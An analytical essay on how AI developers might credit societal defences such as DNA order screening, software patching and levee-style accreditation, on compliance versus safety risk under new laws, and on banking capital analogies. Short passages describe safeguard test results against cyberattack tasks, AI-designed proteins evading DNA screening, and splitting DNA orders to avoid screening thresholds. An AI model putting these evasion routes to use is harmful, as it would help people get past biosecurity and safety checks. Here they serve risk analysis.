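Giving defenders early access also creates accounts that attackers would like to steal. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. In a test of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards blocked all of them for ordinary users and 46 at the first level. They blocked none at the second level, which is meant for teams that simulate attacks. The model completed 34 tasks at that level, as many as it did with no safeguards. Protection against misuse there depends on choosing the right customers and monitoring them.

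Meanwhile, the models that attackers will use next keep improving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, task length would roughly double during a 140-day adaptation period. Even if a developer has justified counting society's defences in one model's risk rating, it therefore has to test those defences again for the next model.

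### Five tests for credit

A developer has an obvious incentive to be generous when it counts other people's defences, because a larger credit lets it release a more dangerous model. It should count a defence only if it can answer yes to five questions:

1. Does the defence exist now?
2. Has anyone measured how well it works?
3. Would it still work if the developer's own safeguards failed?
4. Does it cover the actors in question?
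5. Will someone report it if the defence lapses?

The first question rules out promising research and pending laws. Google DeepMind, for example, has developed a way to watermark proteins designed with AI, which could one day help DNA suppliers spot suspicious orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the method as a proof of concept, so it doesn't yet count as a defence.

The answer to the third question can change the result by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer's filter and DNA screening would each stop 90% of attempts on its own. If they fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both, but if the same trick defeats both, as many as 10% do. An attacker might divide a dangerous design into parts that neither a chatbot's filter nor a DNA supplier would flag. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* raises this problem for DNA screening.

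American flood insurance handles levees in a similar way. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national programme, maps the land behind a levee as an area of reduced flood risk only once it has accredited the levee. The owner must provide a maintenance plan and engineering evidence that the levee would hold back, with some height to spare, a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. An unaccredited levee may be sound, but until FEMA has the evidence to accredit it, most homeowners behind it who have a federally backed mortgage must buy flood insurance.

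Accreditation also specifies how large a flood the levee can withstand. The standard is a flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, so the chance of at least one larger flood over a 30-year mortgage is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). Credit for a defence against AI misuse needs a similar limit, such as "amateurs using models no more capable than GLM-5.3". This limit would need more frequent review than a levee's because attackers, unlike rivers, adapt to defences.

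### DNA order screening

Suppliers that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check whether the customer is legitimate. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from an American think tank, argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA. It counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide.

Nobody knows exactly how many synthetic DNA orders go through screening. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) cited an industry consortium's estimate that its members, who promise to screen, held about 80% of global capacity. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened, and adds that nobody formally oversees the quality of screening.

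Both estimates describe the volume of business, but an attacker needs only one willing supplier. If 80% of the 200 suppliers screened, 40 would not. That level of coverage is still a target for 2030, as is having 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restated both goals in November.

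The little evidence on screening quality is discouraging. The IFP strategy reports that its team had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office with no questions asked. In a 2025 study, many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Experts disputed the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the general finding.

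Suppose screening stops 80% of dangerous orders placed with suppliers that use it, and 70% of suppliers do. On average it stops 56% of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.7), but the result depends on how the attacker places orders.

| How the attacker orders | Chance that screening stops them |
|---|---|
| Once, from a random supplier | 56% |
| From up to three random suppliers, with no consequences if one refuses | 18% |
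| The same, but half of all refusals lead to an arrest | 40% |
| From a supplier they know does not screen | 0% |

If three in ten attackers know where the gap is and the rest order once at random, the average falls from 56% to 39%. The loss of protection is probably greater, because people careful enough to look for the gap are also more likely to succeed at the later steps.

IFP nevertheless argues that suppliers' screening is still useful when one supplier is careless. If attackers can't tell who screens, every order risks an investigation, and some people won't try. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2% of cars had one. In IFP's model of DNA orders, raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly above 50% to 60%. The 56% average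 may therefore be too low where secrecy deters people, although no public data show how many it deters.

New US rules will help somewhat. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that a policy published on 5 November requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must check both customers and orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, with the last parts applying from October 2027. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that it covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, so someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it does not cover the DNA-making machines already in laboratories.

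A terrorist is unlikely to buy DNA with a federal research grant, so the policy reaches terrorists only if suppliers screen all customers. Some suppliers may do so to keep their American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool for this reason. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to act to cover private buyers directly. Senators introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* for this purpose in January 2026, but it has not become law.

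AI itself may also cause screening to fail. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a Microsoft-led study in which AI design tools produced variants of dangerous proteins different enough from known threats to get past suppliers' software. A developer whose model can do this cannot count screening as an independent second barrier.

For now, screening justifies a small credit against unskilled people who order openly from a large supplier, and none against a state with its own equipment. The fifth question raises a security problem, because attackers could use a public list of suppliers that had stopped screening to choose where to order. Suppliers could instead report lapses confidentially to a regulator, and the regulator could tell developers only that overall coverage had fallen.

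### Software patching

Patching passes the first question easily, but most of the available numbers cover only part of the process:

**credit from patching = share of the flaws attackers would use that defenders find × share fixed × share of users who install the fix in time**

If defenders find 60% of those flaws, maintainers fix half of the ones found, and 70% of users install the fixes before an attack, patching stops 21% of the attacks that depend on such flaws. Anthropic's dashboard gives information about the share of found flaws that maintainers fix, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

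VulnCheck's data are relevant to the first factor. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of them. It therefore doubts that the discoveries are as dangerous as Anthropic suggests. The number could also be low because defenders fixed many of the flaws before attackers found them, or because some attacks went unnoticed. But if attackers mostly use other flaws, thousands of repairs may earn very little credit in the risk rating.

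The third factor matters more now that models can turn a published fix into an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, because this exposes people who have not yet installed the fix. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if nobody has fixed it, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028. Shorter deadlines give companies a reason to hurry but leave slow ones more exposed. Hurrying also has risks, since patches written by AI can introduce new flaws.

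Unlike DNA screening, an installed patch stops both amateurs and states from exploiting the flaw it fixes, and an attacker can't get round it by going to a different supplier. A single credit for "patching" would hide differences in whether patches get installed. A developer could instead give substantial credit for a browser that updates itself within days and whose maker publishes installation figures, but should give almost none for old hospital equipment that no longer receives updates.

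### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. This is reassuring if attackers are slow to adopt new tools, but defenders also work in organisations that can be slow to change. The backlog of open-source flaws shows how far they can fall behind in repairing what models find.

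Tse and colleagues, whose framework includes a term for societal resilience, argue that open-weight models can strengthen defences in ways that closed ones cannot. A hospital or bank can use such a model to search for flaws without sending sensitive code to another company. It also doesn't have to wait for a developer to approve its application, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need advanced cyber tools. Tse and colleagues accept that total risk falls only if these defences spread faster than model capabilities improve and reach attackers.

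In July 2026, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Anthropic published a reply in which Dario Amodei opposed a ban on such models but disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

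Both sides have commercial interests: Z.ai, a co-author of the Tse framework, publishes open weights, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their arguments also apply to different areas. A software maker can send the same fix to a billion devices at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Lloyd (2026), in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, calls for giving AI's use in biosecurity solutions at least as much attention as its threats. AI may well speed up vaccine design, but the other steps also take time.

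Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for biology than for software, though it depends on the materials being easy to get. IFP argues that screening could make synthetic DNA harder to get, which would allow more time for vaccines and protective equipment. Gronvall replies that people can also modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they can't show how quickly thousands of hospitals would install a fix or health services would vaccinate a country. To compare the two sides, researchers would need to measure both in the same unit, and time is probably the most practical. In software, they could record how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its fix is published, and how long 90% of users take to install the fix, before and after each major open-weight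 release. If installation time falls by more than exploitation time, defenders are gaining.

In biology, researchers could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and require supervised teams to obtain harmless stand-ins for dangerous DNA themselves. Separate exercises could measure how long health authorities take to detect a simulated outbreak and to produce and deliver a countermeasure. If models shortened the attacker's work by months but the defender's by only weeks, that would support Amodei's view. The case for giving defences more credit would be stronger if screening stopped most teams, including those told to look for a careless supplier.

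None of this would show that defenders need the weights themselves. To test that, researchers would have to compare organisations that use open-weight models with similar ones that have vetted access to a closed model, and count how many serious flaws each group repairs. They would also have to count the organisations that can't get vetted access at all, because open weights could make the largest difference to them.

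## Regulatory change as compliance risk and as safety risk

A new law can strengthen the defences a developer relies on or slow the progress of the open-weight models that attackers use. It can also create duties that the developer might fail to meet. A risk register therefore needs two entries for the law, one for safety risk and one for compliance risk. Safety risk is the likelihood and severity of harm to the public from AI models. Compliance risk is the likelihood that the developer breaks a rule and the resulting cost in fines, lawsuits and lost business.

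Compliance risk and safety risk can differ enormously in scale. A violation of California's SB 53 carries a fine of at most $1 million, while OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework classifies an incident as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That much damage is a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation, so a company that judged danger by its likely fines would greatly underestimate the harm from a catastrophe.

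They can also move in opposite directions, as these hypothetical cases show.

| | Safety risk falls | Safety risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance risk rises | A law makes every developer test its models for biological risk | A law burdens careful developers so heavily that customers move to careless ones abroad |
| Compliance risk falls | A government protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks | A government repeals a security rule, and rivals stop spending on security |

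Some rules would raise compliance risk without changing safety risk. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement on open weights that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Thousands of companies would have had to comply with a new rule, but criminals would still have downloaded the same models.

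### Four routes from a law to safety risk

A law can affect safety risk by changing what the developer does, what its rivals do, how fast open-weight models catch up, or how well society can defend itself. Compliance risk depends almost entirely on the developer's own duties, so the two entries often differ. The table gives the likely direction of each risk for a large American developer in early December 2026.

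| Legal change | Status | Compliance risk | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up | Slightly down |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Up | Slightly down |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 | Up | Little change before the audits |
| EU AI Act duties | In force | Up | Somewhat down |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December | Almost unchanged | Down if companies keep their promises |
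| US rule on remote use of chips | In force since 19 November | Slightly up | Probably down, after a delay |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Upheld in September, rehearing requested | Up for Anthropic | Possibly up |

### The state laws

Large developers in California must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and confidentially summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic wrote that these duties would formalise what it and many other developers already did. For such a company, compliance risk rises because a lapse can now cost money, but safety risk barely changes at first. A developer without these practices would have to change more.

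SB 53 may matter more later, when a company is tempted to drop a commitment. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their practices as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause. The law did not protect this stronger promise, which was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and not in the separate framework it had written for SB 53. Anthropic announced the change openly, which is consistent with its argument about quiet abandonment.

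Fines are only part of the compliance entry. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs allege a breach of a computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot use its model's autonomous action as a defence. If that argument succeeds, SB 53 could cost developers far more than its own penalties.

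New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, but a developer that complies with SB 53 could still violate the New York law. The RAISE Act requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial services department can write further rules. Developers therefore have to watch that office as well as the legislature.

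The act's effect on rivals is limited. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers stopped defining large developers by computing power and adopted California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A company that gives away a very capable model could escape the heaviest duties if it earns little, and giving the model away can itself keep revenue low.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. A developer should raise its compliance-risk rating before then, because it has to find an auditor and organise its records, but it has no reason to lower its safety-risk rating until an audit finds a problem and the developer fixes it.

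### The EU duties and the White House Accord

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The delays that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly applied to separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, so a developer of these models would have been wrong to lower its compliance rating in response.

OpenAI's framework shows how regulatory duties can affect safety. When the company approves a model, it has to record why it considers the residual risk acceptable. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to assess. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so the duty has so far mainly produced a plan to study the risk rather than protection against it.

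The White House Accord has the opposite weakness. It covers useful measures but gives companies almost no legal reason to carry them out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, and President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed in December:

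- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive no report for two years and still have kept its promise. The compliance entry should therefore hardly change, although a company that misled investors about its progress might face other legal trouble. The safety entry should change only when there is evidence that an auditor had access to the models and that the company acted on the findings. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign, so the accord does not directly affect the open-weight models that set the baseline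 for cyberattacks.

### The rule on remote use of chips

American export controls already limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to prevent companies from using remote computing to get round these restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

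Data-centre operators and chip sellers carry most of the new compliance risk. A developer such as Anthropic, which mainly rents computing power for its own use, faces less of this risk than a company like Google, which also rents computing power to others.

The possible safety benefit comes from slower competitors. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. If a company releases an open-weight model every six months, and each is three months behind the closed leaders at release, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With a year between releases, the lag would grow from three months to fifteen and average nine, even if each new model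 were no further behind at release. Defenders would have about three more months on average to prepare.

That estimate assumes no other company fills the gap, but Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo, is not subject to the restriction. Chinese engineers may also learn to do more with fewer chips, as Brookings suggested they did after earlier controls, and nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, which is already in circulation. A developer should record the rule now but lower its safety rating only if the measured lag grows.

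### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Both rulings could stand because they concerned parallel designations under different laws. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

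The dispute fits the compliance entry only loosely, because it was about what Anthropic would agree to, not a rule it had broken. But the commercial cost is of the same kind. Anthropic warned investors that, however the litigation ends, customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

Safety risk could rise in two ways. Federal agencies that used Claude to defend their networks have to switch to something else, which may not be as good. Rivals have also seen that a developer can lose government customers by restricting how they use its model. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Developers need some of that ability to tighten filters and cut off abuse. If other companies give it up to win government contracts,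 the designation will have weakened safeguards on their models too. This effect is plausible, but there is no clear evidence yet that it has happened.

### Repeal and delay

When a government repeals a rule, a developer's compliance risk falls at once. Safety risk may stay the same, or it may rise as rivals relax their safeguards. Suppose a law made three developers block dangerous biological requests. One of them estimated a 10% chance each year of a violation that would cost it $5 million in fines and legal fees. After the repeal, that developer keeps its safeguards, but both rivals weaken theirs.

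| Expected yearly cost | Before repeal | After repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Violations by the developer | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Harm through the developer's models | $10 million | $10 million |
| Harm through its rivals' models | $50 million | $80 million |
| Total harm to the public | $60 million | $90 million |

The developer has done nothing wrong and now faces less legal risk, but the public faces 50% more expected harm. The company might rate compliance risk 4 out of 5 before the repeal and 1 after it, and safety risk 3 before and 4 after. A merged entry that averaged the two would then fall from 3.5 to 2.5, and executives would see an improvement. An entry that took the higher of the two would stay at 4, and they would see no change. Neither figure would prompt anyone to ask what the rivals were doing.

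New York's amendments to the RAISE Act are a milder, real case. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027. If the chance of a violation stayed the same, expected fines would fall by 90%. Governor Kathy Hochul's reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

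The final act should reduce safety risk a little compared with no law, but it gives rivals less reason to be careful, and more time before they have to be, than the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. Enforcement starts just over a year after Hochul's first signature, a delay longer than recent measurements of how far open-weight models lag in cyberattack capability. GLM-5.3's weights came out during that year.

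Full repeal is also possible. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". One successful argument against a state law might defeat all three, so a developer should not treat them as independent protections. With Congress at an impasse over a federal law, the voluntary accord would be the main American replacement. Some compliance risk would remain because the European duties would still apply.

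A repeal can lower compliance risk without raising safety risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that Anthropic suspended all customers' access and restored it once the department lifted the restrictions. During the suspension, attackers could not misuse the models, but defenders could not use them to find flaws either. If defenders benefited more from the models than attackers did, lifting the restrictions reduced both compliance risk and safety risk.

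A developer can prepare for regulatory change by listing the laws its safety rating relies on. OpenAI already records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and the repeal of a rule that binds its rivals could be one such condition.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, is unusually detailed about legal and political risk. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, according to Nolan. The company says it has voluntarily disclosed failures to comply with export controls, and warns that new restrictions on its models could last longer than those in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that Anthropic fears selective enforcement because of its views on safety, and lists a Federal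 Trade Commission inquiry among its disputes with Washington.

Two of the warnings concern rivals. Anthropic expects that stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the second warning, in which Anthropic told investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" receive. Such scrutiny gives a company an incentive to publish less about its models, which reduces its compliance risk but makes it harder for outsiders to notice a danger. A law that requires the same disclosures from every company removes much of that incentive.

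An investor filing is still a poor guide to safety risk, because it is meant to describe what could reduce the value of the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. This is a little harsh, since Anthropic does mention catastrophic and existential risks, warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, and concedes that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. But it doesn't rate how likely such an incident is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger considerably, and notes that it offers to slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If Anthropic will slow down only with the rest of the industry, the absence of rules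 for rivals is a safety risk, even though it creates no compliance risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance framework. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This separation helps outsiders see which promises the law backs, but it also lets a company weaken the voluntary document without necessarily breaking the law.

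### Does compliance work crowd out safety work?

Safety researchers have less time to test models when they have to match one framework to another or prepare a filing for a third state. They lose the most time when rules are vague, as Hochul thought New York's were, or differ for no good reason. A developer that has to report some incidents within 72 hours and others within 15 days needs lawyers to decide which deadline applies, probably during an emergency.

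Legal duties can also bring safety teams money and authority. A manager facing a launch deadline can cut an optional test more easily than a legally required one. Suppose a safety team of 50 people spends 10% of its time on compliance, the equivalent of five full-time staff. If the company hires eight more people for the team because of the law, and the compliance work does not grow, the team gains the equivalent of three full-time staff for other safety work. If the company hires nobody, other safety work shrinks by a tenth.

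The record so far only modestly supports the reply. SB 53 had been in force for months by the time of the Hugging Face incident. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months earlier, and that executives called for faster testing. A legal duty to have a framework evidently did not give those employees enough authority. A more specific duty, such as a requirement to undergo an audit by outsiders with the power to see internal warnings, might have been more effective.

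The objection is also weaker for duties that match existing practice. If Anthropic is right that SB 53 mostly formalised what leading developers already did, the law took little time away from their safety researchers, but it also can't have led them to hire many more. A company could measure which effect is larger by recording how many hours its safety staff spend on legal filings, how many jobs it created because of a law, and how often a legally required assessment changed a decision about a model.

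## External indicators in banking and insurance

Some AI safety frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival is less careful. Banking rules mostly do the opposite. When total lending is growing quickly, every bank may have to hold more capital, even if it has been cautious.

Banks and insurers hold capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders lose anything. Regulators base the required amount partly on the company's own position and partly on outside conditions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets the international standards for banks, and its members put them into national law.

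### Operational risk and its four inputs

Operational risk is the risk of losses from events such as fraud, hacking, computer failures, natural disasters and clerical mistakes. It resembles the risk from an AI model more than the risk of bad loans does, because small incidents are common, disastrous ones are rare and many causes lie outside the company.

Under the 2004 Basel II agreement, a bank could use its own model to calculate its capital for operational risk if its supervisor approved. According to the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), the bank had to hold enough capital to cover a year's losses with a probability of about 99.9%. But it needed only five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach. The chance that five years include a one-in-a-thousand year is about 0.5%, so a bank could learn almost nothing from its own records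 about the losses that matter most. It therefore had to combine four inputs.

| Input | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal losses | What has gone wrong at this bank | Rarely include a disaster |
| External losses | What has gone wrong at other banks | Other banks differ in size and controls |
| Scenarios | Experts' estimates of plausible severe losses | Hard to check |
| Business environment and control factors | Recent changes that past losses don't yet reflect | Someone has to judge how much each factor matters |

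External losses came from public reports or from data that banks pooled. Each record was supposed to include the amount, the size of the business where the loss happened and the causes, so that other banks could judge its relevance and scale it. The Committee prescribed no formula for scaling. A simple one would be:

**scaled loss = other bank's loss × (own revenue ÷ other bank's revenue)ᵃ**

The exponent *a* describes how quickly losses grow with size. Suppose a bank with €20 billion in revenue loses €400 million to a rogue trader, and a bank with €5 billion in revenue wants to scale that loss to its own size. If losses grow in proportion to revenue (*a* = 1), the scaled loss is €100 million. If they grow only with the square root of revenue (*a* = 0.5), it is €200 million. The smaller bank might also adjust the figure for weaker controls, or leave the case out if it has no traders.

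Pooled data are useful only if banks record the same things. The Committee suggested recording losses above a minimum such as €10,000, and asked banks to keep their minimums broadly in line with their peers'. Otherwise, a bank that recorded only losses above €1 million would seem to have fewer incidents than its peers. Using competitors' practice in this way is sensible because it standardises measurement without setting an acceptable level of risk.

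A bank could use the business environment and control factors to change its figure before new losses appeared. It had to justify each factor as a real driver of risk, quantify it where possible and later compare the results with actual losses. If it lowered its figure because of better controls, it also had to allow for increases in risk from a larger or more complex business.

The bank then had to weight the four inputs in a way that outsiders could verify. Guidance posted by the FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, includes the same requirement. The bank could not count the same protection twice. Insurance could reduce the capital requirement by no more than 20%, and only if the insurer was independent, highly rated and required to give at least 90 days' notice before cancelling. Like levee accreditation, these rules gave credit for outside protection only if there was evidence that it would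 hold, but they also capped the credit.

### Why the Committee dropped the advanced approach

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the advanced approach. A review had found it too complex, and banks' models differed so much that their results were hard to compare. This had reduced confidence in banks' capital figures. *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management* (Schwartz, 2016) quotes the Committee's further complaint that some banks had too little capital.

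The rogue trader example shows how such differences can arise. Both values of *a* are defensible, but one gives twice the loss of the other, and a bank makes dozens of similar choices. A bank that wants to hold less capital can pick the option with the lower loss each time without making a clearly wrong choice.

The replacement is a single formula based on financial statements and the bank's own past losses. External losses, scenarios and environment factors are no longer inputs. This change made the results easier to compare but less responsive to new dangers. A bank can still use the old inputs to manage its risks, but not to argue for a lower requirement.

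The failure is discouraging for AI developers, because the banks had supervisors, long records and a common unit of measurement. It happened because each bank could decide how outside information would affect a figure that it had a financial interest in keeping low, so it doesn't show that such information is useless.

### Peers as the standard before 2008

In July 2007, Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had to keep dancing while the music played. A bank that stopped financing risky deals would have lost business to banks that kept financing them. The US government rescued Citigroup sixteen months later.

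A bank that compares itself only with its peers can't detect a mistake that all of them are making. Suppose ten banks each lend €20 for every euro of capital, and all of them later move to €40. Each bank is still average, but a 2.5% loss on its loans would now wipe out its capital, whereas before it would have taken a 5% loss.

Market prices also understated risk shortly before the crisis brought enormous losses. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, fell below their long-term average before the crisis, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). A lack of losses was also a poor guide to risk, because losses can be as low in a reckless expansion as in a healthy one.

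GAO, the US congressional watchdog, notes that the rules at the time of the financial crisis gave banks considerable freedom in modelling their own risks. At the peak of the crisis, many people lost faith in the figures banks reported, according to the Basel Committee's summary of its 2017 reforms in Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D424*.

This evidence shows that common practice and calm markets are poor signs of safety much more strongly than it shows that copying peers caused the crisis. It doesn't prove the second claim, because the crisis had many causes and one executive's remark can't show how common the motive was. A developer that treats a competitor's weak filters as the normal level of caution also risks mistaking common practice for safety.

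### The countercyclical capital buffer

The Committee responded to the crisis partly with a capital requirement that rises during a lending boom. National authorities can set this buffer between zero and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. (They can go higher if they think it necessary.) They start from the gap between private-sector credit, as a percentage of GDP, and its long-term trend:

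**gap = (credit ÷ GDP × 100) − trend**

**buffer guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8, for gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points**

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the guide is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%. The table shows what the guide would mean for a bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in one country.

| Gap | Buffer guide | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
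| 2 points or less | 0% | None |
| 4 points | 0.625% | €1.25 billion |
| 6 points | 1.25% | €2.5 billion |
| 8 points | 1.875% | €3.75 billion |
| 10 points or more | 2.5% | €5 billion |

An international bank's buffer rate is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by its lending in each. If half of its lending were in a country with a 1.25% buffer and the rest in countries with none, its rate would be 0.625%.

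The Committee chose the gap after researchers tested many indicators on past crises and found it the best single measure. Property and share prices often rose before a crisis but fell back too early, so a buffer based on them would have shrunk before banks needed it. Bank profits worked well for some crises and badly for others. Spreads gave a good warning before 2008 but did less well over several cycles, for which data existed in only one country. The thresholds of 2 and 10 points also come from the history of banking crises.

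The buffer therefore rises while conditions look calm and competitors are expanding. All banks that lend in a country face the same rate there, whether or not they helped cause the boom, because a careful bank can still suffer when overindebted customers and businesses stop paying. The measure of credit also includes bonds and loans from non-bank lenders.

The Committee also addressed the fear of losing business to foreign competitors. When one country sets a buffer of up to 2.5%, authorities elsewhere must apply at least the same rate to their own banks' lending in that country. There is no similar arrangement for AI developers.

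Authorities review the buffer at least quarterly. They announce increases up to 12 months in advance so that banks have time to raise capital, but they can cut the buffer immediately. A cut in a crisis lets banks absorb losses and keep lending without breaking capital rules.

### Criticisms of the gap and the positive neutral buffer

The gap can be misleading because it also rises when GDP falls, as the Committee warned. If credit equals 120% of GDP, exactly on trend, and a recession then cuts GDP by 5%, the ratio rises to about 126.3% with no new lending. If the trend hardly moves, the guide jumps from zero to about 1.35%, just when higher requirements could make banks lend less. For this reason, authorities treat the guide as a starting point. They must publish it and explain their decisions, but they may depart from it.

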